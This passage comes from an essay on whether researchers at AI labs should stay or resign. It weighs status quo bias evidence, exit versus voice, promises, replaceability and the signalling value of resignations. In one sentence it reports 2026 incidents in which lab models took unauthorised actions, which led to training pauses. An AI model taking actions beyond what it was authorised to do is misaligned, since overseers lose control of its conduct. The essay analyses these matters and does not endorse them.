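Suppose a researcher runs the system that checks a lab's new models for signs of deception, and nobody else understands it well enough to repair it. If she resigned a week before a release, the lab might go ahead with the checks half working. An applicant who turned down the same job would not cause this disruption, because the lab would not yet rely on her. The researcher's colleagues would also have to cover her work, and they would lose someone who argues for their projects.

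This harm counts against leaving, but much of it depends on when and how she leaves. If training a successor takes three months, she has a reason to stay that long. She has a reason to stay much longer only if nobody could learn the work, or if the lab would not replace her.

A three-week holiday can show whether her colleagues depend on her. They do if a check fails while she is away and nobody can fix it. If the system is still working when she returns, she has probably overestimated how much they need her, even if her inbox is full. She can also ask her manager for someone to train. If an employee says she can't leave because of unfinished work, but has never written down how the system works or asked for a successor, she is helping to keep herself indispensable.

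The work may also never be finished, since each new model needs new checks. James Thomson, an East Asia specialist who worked in the US State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966, described a "curator mentality" among officials in *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968). An official with this mentality inherited a policy towards some country and thought his job was to pass it on intact. Thomson allowed that such inertia can slow rash changes, but thought it had helped sustain a bad policy in Vietnam. A researcher who sees herself as the keeper of her team's project may similarly stop asking whether the project still reduces the risk.

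### Influence, and the choice between leaving and speaking up

Knowledge of a lab and influence over it take years to gain, and a real applicant has neither. (An employee who asks whether she would join today, and imagines being offered her present post, has already counted these advantages.) The usual terms for her options come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People unhappy with an organisation can leave it (exit) or try to change it from within (voice), and loyalty makes them readier to try voice first. Someone who refuses a job offer has little power of exit or voice, since the lab may never learn why she refused.

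Exit can weaken voice. When the parents who complain most about a public school move their children to a private one, the school loses its most active critics, and its officials may be glad to get fewer complaints. If the most worried researchers are the first to leave a lab, there may be nobody to argue for caution at the next release. Hirschman also noticed that people can't fully exit from an organisation whose output affects everyone. A researcher who resigns from a lab still has to live with whatever it builds.

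On the other hand, managers have more reason to listen to someone who might leave. Critics have long complained that Hirschman did not specify how an organisation's response depends on the costs of exit and voice, so an employee can't use his distinction to work out whether leaving or speaking up would work better at her lab.

The largest recent use of voice at the labs was a letter in July 2026 that asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts more than 1,100 signatories, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, while Nolan gives more than 1,300. Nolan adds that, partly in response to the letter, OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models had taken unauthorised actions. But on 28 August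 OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. The letter may have helped bring about a pause, although the incidents might have been enough without it. With so many signatories, each contributed only a small share of whatever the letter achieved.

An employee who stays for her influence should be able to name a decision from the past year that went differently because of her, and a colleague who would confirm it. Being listened to is not enough. Thomson saw how the Johnson administration made its doubters feel at home. George Ball, a senior official at the State Department, became the in-house devil's advocate on Vietnam, and his colleagues occasionally invited him to state his objections. Ball presumably felt that he had fought for what was right, and the others felt that they had given him a fair hearing, but the war continued to escalate. Thomson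 admits that he felt a "sense of dignity and acceptance" when his own superior called him his "favorite dove".

The administration also used its doubters to reassure critics outside. One of Thomson's colleagues, who had serious doubts about the war, spent three quarters of his working time on public relations for it. Thomson himself had to prepare a pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and he tried and failed to add a question mark to the title. A safety researcher might check her calendar for the same pattern. If she spends more time telling outsiders that the lab takes safety seriously than arguing with the people who decide on releases, the lab may be using her to influence the public.

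Thomson's best-known idea is the "effectiveness trap", in which an official keeps quiet about one issue so that people will listen to him about later ones. Keeping quiet is sensible if, for example, an employee's objection today has a 10 percent chance of changing a minor decision but would cut her chance of changing a major decision next spring from 40 percent to 20. But someone who has been saving her influence for three years, and can't say what for, probably won't use it.

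Thomson wrote from memory about a single government, and he conceded that things might have got worse faster if Ball had kept silent or left earlier. Still, his account suggests deciding in advance what would count as having lost one's voice. Carlsmith did this before he joined Anthropic. He and the company agreed that he would need approval only for public writing about his work there, and could otherwise write freely if he made clear that he was speaking for himself. He says that if he finds he can't do roughly the public writing he wants to do, he will view this as "a strong reason to leave".

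### Promises

An employee may have promised to stay, which gives her a reason that an applicant lacks. Suppose she persuaded a friend to give up a secure university post by promising to lead their project until it was finished. Most people think she should keep her word even if breaking it would do slightly more good. Promises would be of little use if people broke them whenever something better came up.

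If the promise is real, she can say whom she made it to, what she promised and until when. She can also ask her friend to release her from it. An ordinary employment contract is rarely a promise of this kind, because it usually allows her to resign with notice. Declaring a general commitment to the company's mission is not such a promise either. If she now believes the company is failing in its mission, she may serve that mission better elsewhere.

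A promise can also lapse when the other side changes the terms. According to The Next Web, in February 2026 Anthropic abandoned a unilateral commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published rules for managing the risks of more capable models. An employee who had agreed to stay on the understanding that the company would keep that commitment could reasonably consider herself released. No promise obliges her to take part in something seriously wrong, just as a man who has promised to drive his friend to the bank can refuse when he learns that the friend intends to rob it.

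### Who would do the work instead

When someone turns down a job at a lab, the lab hires the next candidate, who may be almost as good. Suppose an applicant would do 100 units of useful work in her first year and the runner-up would do 95. If she declines, the lab loses 5 units of work.

Suppose she accepts, and after four years she does 150 units a year. If she then resigns, her post stays empty for six months, and a newcomer who works at 100 units a year does 50 units in the rest of the year. The lab loses 100 units that year, twenty times what it would have lost if she had never joined. It then loses up to 50 units a year until the newcomer catches up.

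An experienced employee is harder to replace than she was as an applicant. This gives her a strong new reason to stay if her work reduces the risk of catastrophe, and an equally strong reason to leave if it increases the risk. A pretraining researcher who took the job because "someone else would do it anyway" may have been nearly right at the time, but after four years this is much less true, because nobody else would do the work as well or as soon.

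An engineer can estimate how hard she is to replace by looking at what happened when a colleague of similar experience left, including how long the post stayed empty and which projects slipped. It helps to do this before she decides which conclusion she wants. If she does both safety work and training runs, she may feel irreplaceable in the first and easily replaceable in the second. Both beliefs could be true, but she has reason to be suspicious because both favour staying.

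Safety researchers at Anthropic may be easier to replace than they think, because so many others work there. Carlsmith acknowledges the worry that the company already employs too many of the people who care most about AI safety, which could encourage groupthink and leave other organisations with too few of them. He joined anyway because he thought Anthropic was a notably better place for his project. If a colleague could take over most of an employee's work, the employee has a weaker reason to stay, and a non-profit may gain more from hiring her than the lab would lose.

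It can also be hard to tell whether safety work reduces the risk. An employee could ask what the lab would do if her team disappeared. If it would release its next model on the same day anyway, her team isn't speeding up the release, and any dangers it finds and fixes are a gain. If the lab would wait until it had rebuilt the team, her work also lets it release the model sooner. Her work may still be worthwhile if her tests are good enough to stop a dangerous release, but a weak test that everyone trusts could do more harm than no test.

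### What a resignation can signal

An insider may have a reason to leave that an outsider does not have for refusing to join, because a resignation can make the news and a declined offer almost never does. Some critics of the labs argue that safety researchers should resign to alarm the public and policymakers.

Coxon's announcement shows how large the effect can be. Within two days it had more than 150 million views (Forlini 2026). By then, according to Lichtenberg, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and a former Treasury minister in Britain had called for an international treaty on superintelligence. But other researchers had said much the same with far less effect, even in the well-known cases. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 warning that "the world is in peril",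 drew about 1 million in 48 hours.

Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to timing. Public opinion turned against data centres in February and March 2026, so by September many people were ready to hear bad news about the AI industry. He also cites work by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein on "availability cascades", in which a belief seems more plausible simply because people keep encountering it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the number of views is not evidence that Coxon was right. The next person who resigns also can't use that number to predict how many people will listen to her.

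Whether an audience believes a warning depends partly on what the speaker gave up to make it. Axios contrasted Coxon, who left before his shares vested, with researchers who had resigned over safety after years of work and presumably after vesting. When Sharma left, PC Gamer joked that "maybe his stocks just vested or something". He also said he would become "invisible for a period of time", which is a poor way to follow up a warning. An employee who wants her resignation to have an effect should decide beforehand what she will ask people to do. Forlini mainly criticized Coxon for alarming the public without telling them what to do.

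Coxon's warning carried so far partly because people who had stayed at the company backed it. Hubinger and Marks supported it, and Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, called it "broadly accurate". If all three had resigned a month earlier, there might have been nobody inside the company willing to confirm it. This suggests that an employee should ask what she could say after leaving that she can't say now. Hubinger published his estimate of the chance of extinction while leading a team at the company, so he did not need to resign to say it, though resigning would have shown how much he was prepared to give up for his beliefs.

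Staying also sends a signal, though a vague one. Carlsmith worried that taking the job would suggest more approval of Anthropic than he felt, so he wrote his essay partly to prevent this. An essay in Foreign Affairs about Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary who stayed in office despite his doubts about the Vietnam War, argued that if more senior officials were willing to resign over their convictions, citizens could trust that those who remained believed in their work. As things are, an outsider can't tell whether a researcher stays at a lab because she supports its plans or because she hopes to change them, unless she says so.

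### Keeping something because it already exists

Some employees would want to stay even if they could join a better team elsewhere, because they value the one they have. In *Rescuing conservatism*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defended a bias towards keeping valuable things even when one could replace them with more valuable ones. He argued that people can value a thing as the particular thing it is, or because of its special relation to them, and not only for how much value it has. Nebel illustrates this with the biblical story of Job. After God lets Satan destroy his family, Job has ten more children, but they do not make up for the ones he lost.

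Cohen accepted that existing things should sometimes be replaced. Bader (2013) expresses the condition for replacement as an inequality in a review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the book containing Cohen's essay. Let x be the value of the existing thing, y the value of its replacement, and Δ(x) the extra value the existing thing has as that particular thing. One should replace it only if y − x > Δ(x). If a team has a value of 50 and an extra value of 8, a new team with a value of 55 is not a good enough replacement, but one with a value of 60 is.

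Nebel uses this principle to defend some of the preferences that the reversal test casts doubt on. A person who opposes both raising and lowering human intelligence could say that either change would damage existing ways of life that are worth preserving. She then has a reason to prefer the status quo, and the reason would disappear if something else were the status quo. Her preference is status quo bias in Nebel's neutral sense, but it is rational. Nebel calls this defense only a "partial" rescue because the benefits of a change may still outweigh what it would destroy.

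Nebel includes institutions, practices and traditions among the things people may have reason to preserve, and gives the University of Oxford as an example. He doubts that the original recipe for Coca-Cola qualifies, because it isn't valuable for its own sake. A safety research team is more like the recipe in this respect, so it probably doesn't qualify either. Its purpose is to make AI safer, and if another team would do that better, little would be lost by replacing it.

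A safety culture has a somewhat better claim to be valued for itself. If people at a lab have learned to report their own mistakes and to give executives unwelcome news, someone might value that way of working together for its own sake, as well as for the accidents it prevents. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that people who judge acts by their consequences can also explain many of Cohen's cases, by counting features such as historical significance towards a thing's value. Few teams at AI labs are old enough to have much historical significance.

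A culture worth preserving gives an employee a reason to stay only if her departure would endanger it. A culture that 200 people share will probably survive one resignation. The culture must also still exist or have been lost recently. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, argues that the disposition to preserve valuable things extends to restoring those we have recently lost, and that it fades gradually after the loss. An employee might therefore stay to bring back the openness her lab had before it grew, but she would need a realistic chance of succeeding, and her reason would weaken with each year she failed.

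Quigley traces the bias to attachment. Breaking an attachment is painful, and a person who is always looking for something better may be less happy than one who accepts some of what she has, as in a marriage. This is probably closer to what most employees feel about their teams than Cohen's idea of particular value. But this reason is largely personal, and an employee's contentment counts for little against a danger to everyone else. Nebel also gives the example of Erin, who becomes a painter after years of failing as a dancer and then learns that she could succeed at dancing after all. If she went back to dancing, she would lose her idea of herself as a painter. That gives her some reason not to go back, but Nebel thinks it may be very weak.

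Bader also objected that if existing things have extra value, a replacement will have it too once it exists. An employee could be reluctant to leave her team for a slightly better one, then be glad a year later that she had left. If she can foresee this, it seems odd to let her present team's extra value decide whether she stays.

Cohen's principle does not support preserving something harmful. Nebel notes that keeping the status quo sometimes means keeping "bearers of disvalue". An employee who believes that her lab does more harm than good can't use the principle to defend the lab. She could still cite the value of her team, but she would have to weigh it against the harm her own work does. Bader asks whether Cohen should also accept an opposite bias, in favour of getting rid of existing bad things. He shows that this bias could lead a person to repeatedly replace something bad with something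 slightly worse. Someone who left her lab for a more reckless one, just to be rid of the first, would be making this mistake.

### When the cost of stopping is no excuse

A team usually recovers from a resignation within months, whereas an employee who stays for three years contributes for three years to whatever the lab builds. Her resignation would disrupt her colleagues' work only once, so avoiding that disruption can justify only a limited stay. She can keep using her influence for as long as she stays, so it belongs in the yearly comparison between the jobs, alongside the harm.

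Some people would reject the whole calculation. An accountant who discovers that her firm is defrauding pensioners should stop falsifying the accounts even if her colleagues would struggle without her. On this view, if the nature of the work makes it wrong to join a lab, it is also wrong to stay, and the range of inaction disappears. One of Coxon's complaints was an objection of this kind. According to The Next Web, he said that private companies should not decide by themselves to develop such technology. An employee who agrees with him can't answer the complaint by pointing to the good she does inside, because employing careful people does not give a company the right to impose a risk on everyone.

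Carlsmith has a reply that works for some employees. He thinks Anthropic does more good than harm, though he is less sure of this than he would like to be, and he does not treat it as decisive. He knows people working on safety at institutions he considers much more likely to be harmful, and he believes they are right to be there, on moral principle as well as for the expected results. He judges their choice by whether their own work there is good. A researcher who tests models for deception can argue that her work is good, but this is harder for someone who trains the models if she believes that more capable models are the source of the danger to everyone.

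An employee who concludes that she is doing wrong may still owe her colleagues an orderly departure. She can refuse to do any more training runs and spend her notice period handing over the safety checks. If the lab won't allow this, she should leave at once, and her colleagues can fairly blame the lab in part for the disruption.

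## Evidence that people stay too long, and that asking the question helps

An employee has good reason to test her decision to stay only if people tend to stay in jobs too long and imagining a different starting point helps to correct this. Researchers have often found that people favour an option they already have, and some of this evidence concerns jobs. It is much less certain that asking a reversal question helps people decide better.

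### Choosing between academic jobs

In 1988 Samuelson and Zeckhauser published the first controlled experiments on status quo bias. They gave a questionnaire to 486 students at Boston University and Harvard, most of them first-year business students. Each question had a neutral version, in which every option was new, and other versions in which one option was already in place. No student saw two versions of the same question.

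One question was about teaching jobs at four colleges, which differed in location, prestige, salary and the chance of a permanent post. Some students imagined they had just finished a degree and had all four offers. Others imagined they already worked at one of the colleges and could move to any of the other three.

| Job | Chose it from four new offers | Stayed in it | Left another job for it |
|---|---|---|---|
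| East Coast | 52% | 65% | 29% |
| First West Coast | 2% | 12% | 8% |
| Second West Coast | 39% | 66% | 40% |
| Midwest | 7% | 15% | 9% |

Every job was more popular with students who imagined already having it than with new graduates, who were in effect answering whether they would join today. The difference between staying in a job and moving into it was statistically significant for the two popular jobs but not for the other two.

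When students chose between only two jobs, the results were erratic. Of the new graduates, 26 percent preferred a West Coast job to an East Coast one, but 79 percent of students who already had the West Coast job kept it. In another pairing, 23 percent of graduates chose the Midwest job, and only 32 percent of students who already had it kept it. Each of these groups had fewer than 40 students, so neither result is reliable on its own.

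Samuelson and Zeckhauser combined the answers to six of their questions and fitted a rough formula, S = 0.17 + 0.83N. N is the share of people who choose an option when no option is the status quo, and S is the share who choose it when it is the status quo. By this formula, making an option the status quo raises its share from 80 percent to only 83 percent, but from 10 percent to 25 percent. If the formula applied to AI labs, the bias would matter most in jobs that few people would accept today.

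Some of the students who stayed may have been in the range of inaction, put off by the burden of moving across the country rather than biased. Samuelson and Zeckhauser argued that such transition costs played no essential part in their questions, but their list of decisions without these costs does not include the job question. When seminar audiences raised the objection, Samuelson and Zeckhauser reworded several other questions to rule out transition costs and got much the same answers. They did not reword the job question.

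Their question about offices deals with the objection better. Students imagined running a small consulting firm that could move between an older building and a newer, more convenient one, and most were told that the new landlord would pay the moving costs. Those who started in the older building would accept a rent increase of about 10 percent of the new rent to move. Those who started in the newer building wanted a rent cut of about 22 percent to move out. The midpoint is 16 percent, so on average the students treated a move in either direction as if it cost an extra 6 percent of the rent. Some of that may be the nuisance of moving, which the landlord's payment wouldn't cover.

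Another question is relevant to an employee who applies the reversal test to how she divides her time. Students had to divide water between a town and local farms during a drought, and read how much the previous water commissioner had given the town. When that figure was 100,000 acre-feet, they gave the town an average of 153,000, and when it was 300,000, they gave it 200,000. The previous decision influenced them, but they moved a long way from it. An engineer who spends 60 percent of her time on training runs may similarly settle on a figure too close to 60, even after careful thought.

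In all these questions, someone else had set the status quo, but an employee usually chose her own job. Samuelson and Zeckhauser's questions about leasing aircraft are closer to her situation in that respect. Students chose a fleet for an airline and then chose again a year later under a different economic forecast. In the clearest version, 87 percent of those who began with a good forecast leased a large fleet, compared with 66 percent of those who had a good forecast after first choosing under a bad one. However, only two of the four versions showed a statistically significant effect of this kind.

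### Health plans and pensions

People also stick with their earlier choices for years when the decisions are real. Established members of Harvard's health plans rarely switched. More than ten times as many would have had to switch for their mix of plans to roughly match that of new members. But as with the comparison by age, some may have wanted to keep a doctor they knew.

Pension savers had less reason to keep their original choice. American university teachers could split their contributions between a fund of mostly bonds and a fund of shares, and could change the split for future contributions every year at no charge. Nearly all of those surveyed knew this, but only 28 percent had ever changed their split, even though the average member had belonged for 12 years. Only a third thought their original choice was informed, and a quarter called it a guess. Most who had changed could give a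 reason, but very few of the others had a particular reason for not changing.

This is good evidence that people can fail to revisit an important decision, but weaker evidence that they were wrong not to. If existing members' choices had been badly out of date, they should have differed from those of new members of the same age, and in most age groups the differences were small. The clearest gap was among people aged 60 and over, where 38 percent of new members put everything into the safer fund, compared with 33 percent of existing members. Samuelson and Zeckhauser suggested that some existing members were keeping a plan they had made when retirement was far away.

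An AI lab employee may be in a similar position if her job made sense when she expected dangerous AI in 20 years and she now expects it in three. The pension data can't show how common this is, but they suggest that a person can go a decade without thinking about a change, even when she knows she is free to make it and it would cost her no money.

### Which results held up

Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the 1988 questions with American adults recruited online. They ran two experiments, with 311 and 316 people, and registered their plans in advance. The original results needed checking because, by Xiao and colleagues' estimate, the 1988 experiments had on average only a 57 percent chance of detecting effects of the size they reported.

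The bias appeared again in three of the four questions. It was strongest when people divided a road safety budget, weaker when they chose between academic jobs, and weaker still when they chose investments. The odds of choosing a given academic job were 1.8 to 4.9 times as high when it was the person's current job as when they worked elsewhere. These effects were generally larger than in 1988, although only one of the four jobs passed both of Xiao and colleagues' statistical tests.

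The fourth question was about the colour of a new car. The dealer had promised a car in one colour, and then cars in three other colours arrived. The 1988 students tended to keep the colour they expected, but Xiao and colleagues found little or no such tendency. They pointed out that a buyer could switch colours just by telling the dealer and knew exactly what she would get, whereas people considering a move to another college might have thought about moving house, making new friends and finding out too late that they disliked the new job.

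If that explanation is right, part of what looks like bias in the job question is reasonable caution. But there are other explanations, and caution doesn't easily explain all the results. People usually know which colours they like, and nobody had freely chosen the first car. The budget question produced the strongest effect even though it mentioned no disadvantage of changing the budget. People may have assumed there was one, or that whoever set the budget had a good reason.

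### Loss aversion or inertia

Researchers disagree about why people favour the status quo. Loss aversion is a common explanation, but Samuelson and Zeckhauser thought it was only a partial one, because they found the bias in questions that did not describe the options as gains or losses. Two of their examples were the questions about car colours and the safety budget. Of these, only the safety budget result replicated well.

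Another explanation is inertia, where people carry on because deciding takes effort. This fits the pension savers, who could keep their old split by doing nothing. It fits the questionnaires less well, because the students had to tick a box whatever they chose. They may still have avoided the effort of comparing the options, though. Xiao and colleagues review several other causes, including regret and a tendency to assume that whatever exists is good, and doubt that any single cause explains the whole bias.

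The disagreement matters because the causes call for different remedies. If an employee overweights losses, imagining herself as an outsider with no job at the lab to lose should help. If she is putting off a decision, the wording of the question may not matter, and a deadline might work just as well.

### Tossing a coin over whether to quit

In *Heads or Tails*, Levitt (2020) tested whether people who stay would have been better off leaving, which questionnaires can't show. He set up a website where people struggling with a decision could toss a virtual coin. In most cases heads meant making a change within two months, and tails meant keeping things as they were for at least that long. Of the 22,511 usable tosses, 2,186 were about quitting a job, the most common of the decisions Levitt classed as important. He sent surveys after two months and again after six.

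It would not have been enough to compare people who quit with people who stayed, because they may have differed in other ways. The coin made the two groups alike on average, and it changed what some people did. Levitt could then estimate the effect of quitting on happiness by dividing one difference by another:

effect of quitting = (average happiness after heads − average happiness after tails) ÷ (share who quit after heads − share who quit after tails)

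The table gives his estimates, with 95 percent margins of error calculated from his standard errors.

| Decision | Extra changes after heads, at two and six months | Effect of the change on happiness at two months | Effect at six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quitting a job | 5.9 and 7.0 percentage points | 0.9 (± 3.5) | 5.2 (± 4.5) |
| All important decisions | 11.1 and 11.2 percentage points | 0.6 (± 1.0) | 2.2 (± 1.3) |
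| All decisions | 24.9 and 21.1 percentage points | 0.04 (± 0.3) | 0.5 (± 0.4) |

Levitt describes the happiness scale as having seven points in some places and ten in another, but average answers of around 7 fit only a ten-point scale.

After six months, people who had made an important change because of the coin toss were much happier than they would otherwise have been. If people decided well, those who were truly undecided should have done about equally well either way, so Levitt concluded that people may be too cautious about major decisions.

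He also found that they were slow to act. Two months after the toss, about half the people who got heads had made the change, while three-quarters of those who got tails had kept things as they were. People had made fewer changes than they predicted before tossing. By six months they had made slightly more than predicted, although the predictions covered only the first two months. Many seem to have been late in making a change rather than permanently stuck.

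### How far to trust the estimate for jobs

An increase of 5.2 points from quitting a job is hard to believe, because it is about half the scale and roughly twice the typical spread between people. The margin of error runs from 0.7 to 9.7 points, so the experiment suggests that quitting helped but provides little evidence about how much.

The estimate is so uncertain because the coin changed few people's minds about their jobs. After six months, the average happiness of the heads and tails groups differed by only about 0.36 points. Levitt's method divides this by 0.07, the extra share who quit. If the coin had caused 10 percent of people to quit instead of 7, the same difference in happiness would have produced an estimate of 3.6.

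The method also assumes that the coin affected happiness only by changing the decision. Suppose some people who got heads didn't quit but felt encouraged to ask for a better role, and this raised average happiness among everyone who got heads by 0.1 points. Dividing by 0.07 would then wrongly add about 1.4 points to the estimated benefit of quitting.

Levitt reports happiness estimates for 20 decisions, and at six months only quitting a job and ending a relationship had statistically significant effects. With 20 decisions, one such result could easily be due to chance. Quitting a job had no statistically significant effect on three of his other measures: whether people thought they had decided correctly, would decide the same way again, and felt better off than six months earlier. The combined result for important decisions is more reliable and deserves more weight in an employee's decision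 than the estimate for quitting a job.

Even a real increase in happiness after six months would not prove that people had stayed too long. In the earlier worked example, the researcher breaks even 18 months after leaving, so she has no reason to prefer either choice if she would otherwise stay exactly 18 more months. If she left because of a coin toss, most of the downsides might come in the first few months, during the job search and the move. She would then be happier by the sixth month than if she had stayed, even though staying would not have been a mistake.

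Levitt's survey after two months should have caught some of this early loss. It found no loss from quitting, but its margin of error was 3.5 points, so it could have missed a large one. For important decisions taken together, people who had made a change because of the coin toss were already more likely at two months to say they had decided correctly, which counts against the idea that they were merely past the worst.

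Missing answers are another concern. Only 1,362 people answered the two-month survey about quitting a job, or 62 percent of the number of tosses. Fewer answered at six months, partly because the experiment ended before 3,655 participants in the whole study were due their second survey. Levitt asked participants to name a friend or relative who could report on them, and about 30 percent did. For important decisions, these reports showed no sign that happy people who got heads were especially likely to reply. But there were too few reports to repeat his main estimate using the friends' view of how happy someone was.

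The participants were also unusual. Many were fans of Levitt's *Freakonomics* books and podcast, and they tended to be young, male and highly educated. All of them already knew they had a decision to make and were willing to let a coin influence it. A lab employee who has never asked whether to stay may be quite different from them. She might gain more from leaving if she has ignored a problem for longer, or less if she is content.

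The most important limitation is that Levitt measured the happiness of the person who made the decision. A researcher who left and felt better would count as a success even if her safety project collapsed and a dangerous model was released unchecked. An employee therefore can't use the experiment to judge whether leaving would be better for the world. At most, it gives her some reason to think leaving would be less unpleasant than she fears, which matters if that fear keeps her in a job she believes is harmful.

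### Reversed experience machines

Experiments with Nozick's experience machine resemble the reversal questions more closely. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* describes a test in which 66 of 79 students (84 percent) preferred reality to the machine.

De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, argues that status quo bias and aversion to risk may explain why people refuse the machine. He draws partly on his 2010 experiment, in which students imagined learning that their whole life had been a simulation and decided whether to unplug. Each version went to 24 students. Only three chose to unplug when their real life was in a maximum-security prison. In a later version, students were told only that life outside was nothing like the life they had known, and 59 percent chose to stay in the machine.

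Most people in one group kept reality, and most in another kept the simulation. The size of the difference is uncertain because the groups were small and came from different places, and because De Brigard did not ask his own students Nozick's original question.

In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) removed possible distortions one at a time and measured how much answers changed. Students were 12 percentage points more willing to recommend the machine to a stranger than to choose it for themselves. Support rose by another 12 points when the stranger had divided his life between the machine and reality. An earlier run gave a similar result, with 75 of 124 students recommending the machine to the stranger with a mixed past, compared with 45 of 93 when his past was not mixed.

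The stranger question may therefore change some lab employees' answers too, although Weijers tested it only on an imaginary choice.

His later work makes it less clear that the change removes a bias. He asked 140 American adults whether they should accept a permanent place in a machine, and 42 percent said yes. He asked another 101 people the same question but added that all their family and friends had already accepted machines of their own, and 68 percent said yes. Weijers now suspects that most or all of the apparent status quo bias in such experiments may be a wish to keep existing relationships.

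An employee could borrow this design by imagining that her five closest colleagues had already left the lab and asking whether she would still stay. If she would leave too, she is staying mainly to be with them, not for what her work does for the world.

People in these experiments often stray from the question, and someone imagining a job offer could do the same. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of those who refused the machine in Weijers's test had ignored part of the description, for example by worrying that the machine might break down. Training in philosophy doesn't seem to prevent this. In a 2018 study by Guido Löhr, 46 percent of the philosophers who preferred reality had imagined the case wrongly in some way, compared with 39 percent of the other people who preferred it.

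### Does asking the question help?

None of these experiments tested a reversal question as a remedy, and the experience-machine cases had nothing to do with careers. Researchers gave different versions of a question to different groups and compared their answers. The experiments show that mismatches are common, but no participant had to resolve one. An employee who uses a reversal question has to answer both versions herself, notice any mismatch and decide what to do about it.

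An employee who says she would not join today may well explain that answer away. When Samuelson and Zeckhauser told their students about the results, most accepted that people in general were biased but doubted that they themselves were. The employee can likewise decide that her own reasons for staying are sound, and she may be right. Samuelson and Zeckhauser thought the bias was harder to correct than an arithmetic error, which people recognise as soon as someone points it out. They saw "no obvious ways to avoid" the bias beyond asking people to weigh all the options evenly, though they wrote this 18 years before Bostrom and Ord published the reversal test.

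The pension fund sent each saver a yearly forecast based on her present split. Samuelson and Zeckhauser thought that sending forecasts for several splits, without marking which one was hers, might substantially reduce the bias, but they did not test this. An employee could try something similar by writing a page about her own job and a page about the alternative, both in the form of job offers, and asking someone who doesn't know where she works to choose between them.

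An outsider's view may help in another way. In a classroom exercise at Boston University, students decided whether to launch a product, and over 90 percent did. They then read that the first year had gone badly, and about 60 percent chose to continue. Other students got the same bad news but read that different managers had launched the product, and only about 35 percent continued. It seems easier to stop something that someone else started, although the exercise can't show which group was right.

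Weak evidence matters less for asking a reversal question than for acting on the answer. She can spend an evening thinking about whether she would join today, and she might discover something important. But to resign because of the answer alone, she would need to know that it was more reliable than the judgement it replaced, and these experiments don't show that.

Researchers could test the join-today question directly by finding people who were unsure about their jobs, asking half of them that question and the other half simply whether they should stay, and following both groups for a year or two. If 30 percent of people would otherwise leave and the question raised this to 36 percent, an increase about the size of the coin's effect on quitting, the study would need roughly 960 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Researchers would also have to measure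 more than resignations, because a question that merely made people restless would increase those too. They could later ask people whether they were glad of their decisions, but for employees of AI labs this would not measure how those decisions affected everyone else.

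## When the test gives no verdict or a misleading one

The join-today question could mislead a particular employee even if a trial showed that it helps people on average. She might answer it carefully and honestly and still learn nothing from it, because the answer depends on something other than her starting point.

### Disagreement about the risk

Suppose Ana and Ben train models together at the same lab, and both could move to the same non-profit. Ana puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 percent and Ben puts it at 20 percent. Apart from the danger, each values two years at the lab 50 points more than two years at the non-profit. Each subtracts 5 points per percentage point of risk for the harm their own work does. The lab job is then better by 45 points for Ana and worse by 50 for Ben. If joining loses them 20 points and leaving loses them 15, as in the earlier worked example, Ana would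 join and should stay, while Ben would not join and should leave.

Neither answer depends on where they start, so the test gives no sign of status quo bias in either of them. It also doesn't tell them who is right. With these values, anyone whose estimate is below 6 percent would join and stay, and anyone whose estimate is above 13 percent would do neither. (Between the two is the range of inaction.)

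Clarke warned that the reversal test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord recognised, and it seems to achieve little here. The test requires someone to give a reason, and somebody then has to judge whether the reason is good enough. Ana's reason for staying is that the risk seems small to her. Ben will reject it because the risk seems large to him. If neither has any evidence or argument that ought to change the other's mind, the test leaves their disagreement unresolved.

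It matters a lot whether argument could settle the disagreement. According to The Next Web, some researchers put the risk near zero because they don't expect the jump in capability that others fear. New evidence about that prediction arrives every few months. Ana and Ben could split their estimates into steps to see how much of their disagreement comes from predictions like this one.

| Step | Ana | Ben |
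|---|---|---|
| AI far beyond human ability arrives within ten years | 20% | 80% |
| If it does, its developers fail to align it | 25% | 50% |
| If they fail, a catastrophe follows | 20% | 50% |
| Chance of all three | 1% | 20% |

Ana and Ben disagree most about the first step. If Ana accepted Ben's 80 percent after seeing new models, her total would rise to 4 percent and she would still join. If she also accepted his 50 percent for the second step, her total would rise to 8 percent, and she should stay but would no longer join. They now know which evidence to look for, and that agreeing about the speed of progress wouldn't by itself change Ana's answer.

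If each thinks the other is an equally good judge, they could instead compromise by averaging their estimates. They would first have to agree on a method, because the choice changes the decision. Neither would join at 10.5 percent, the ordinary average, but both would join at about 4.5 percent, the geometric mean (the square root of the two estimates multiplied together).

A disagreement about values is harder to resolve because no forecast will settle it. Bostrom and Ord point out that anyone judging a major change is uncertain both about what will happen and about how good or bad it would be. Two employees might agree that the chance of extinction is 5 percent but disagree about how bad extinction would be, because one counts only the eight billion people alive today and the other also counts everyone who would never be born.

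Bostrom and Ord accept that such judgements rest partly on intuition, but they think that removing a strong bias can sometimes improve a judgement more than gathering facts. Ana can apply the test to her estimate by asking whether she would still say 1 percent if she had spent the past four years at the non-profit. If she suspects she would say 8 percent, her job may be influencing her decision by changing her estimate of the risk. The test can't help with any disagreement that remains after both of them have checked their estimates this way.

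### A person the job has shaped

Imagining a different past is harder for someone whose opinions have changed at work. A researcher who has spent five years at a lab may sincerely say that she would join today. She can imagine not having the job, but she still answers with the beliefs, friendships and ambitions she acquired there.

Her yes is then weak evidence that she is right to stay. Suppose she thinks her good opinion of the lab is equally likely to come from what she has learned or from what the people around her believe. Suppose also that she would say yes 90 percent of the time in the first case and 85 percent in the second. Her yes raises the probability of the first case from 50 percent to about 51.

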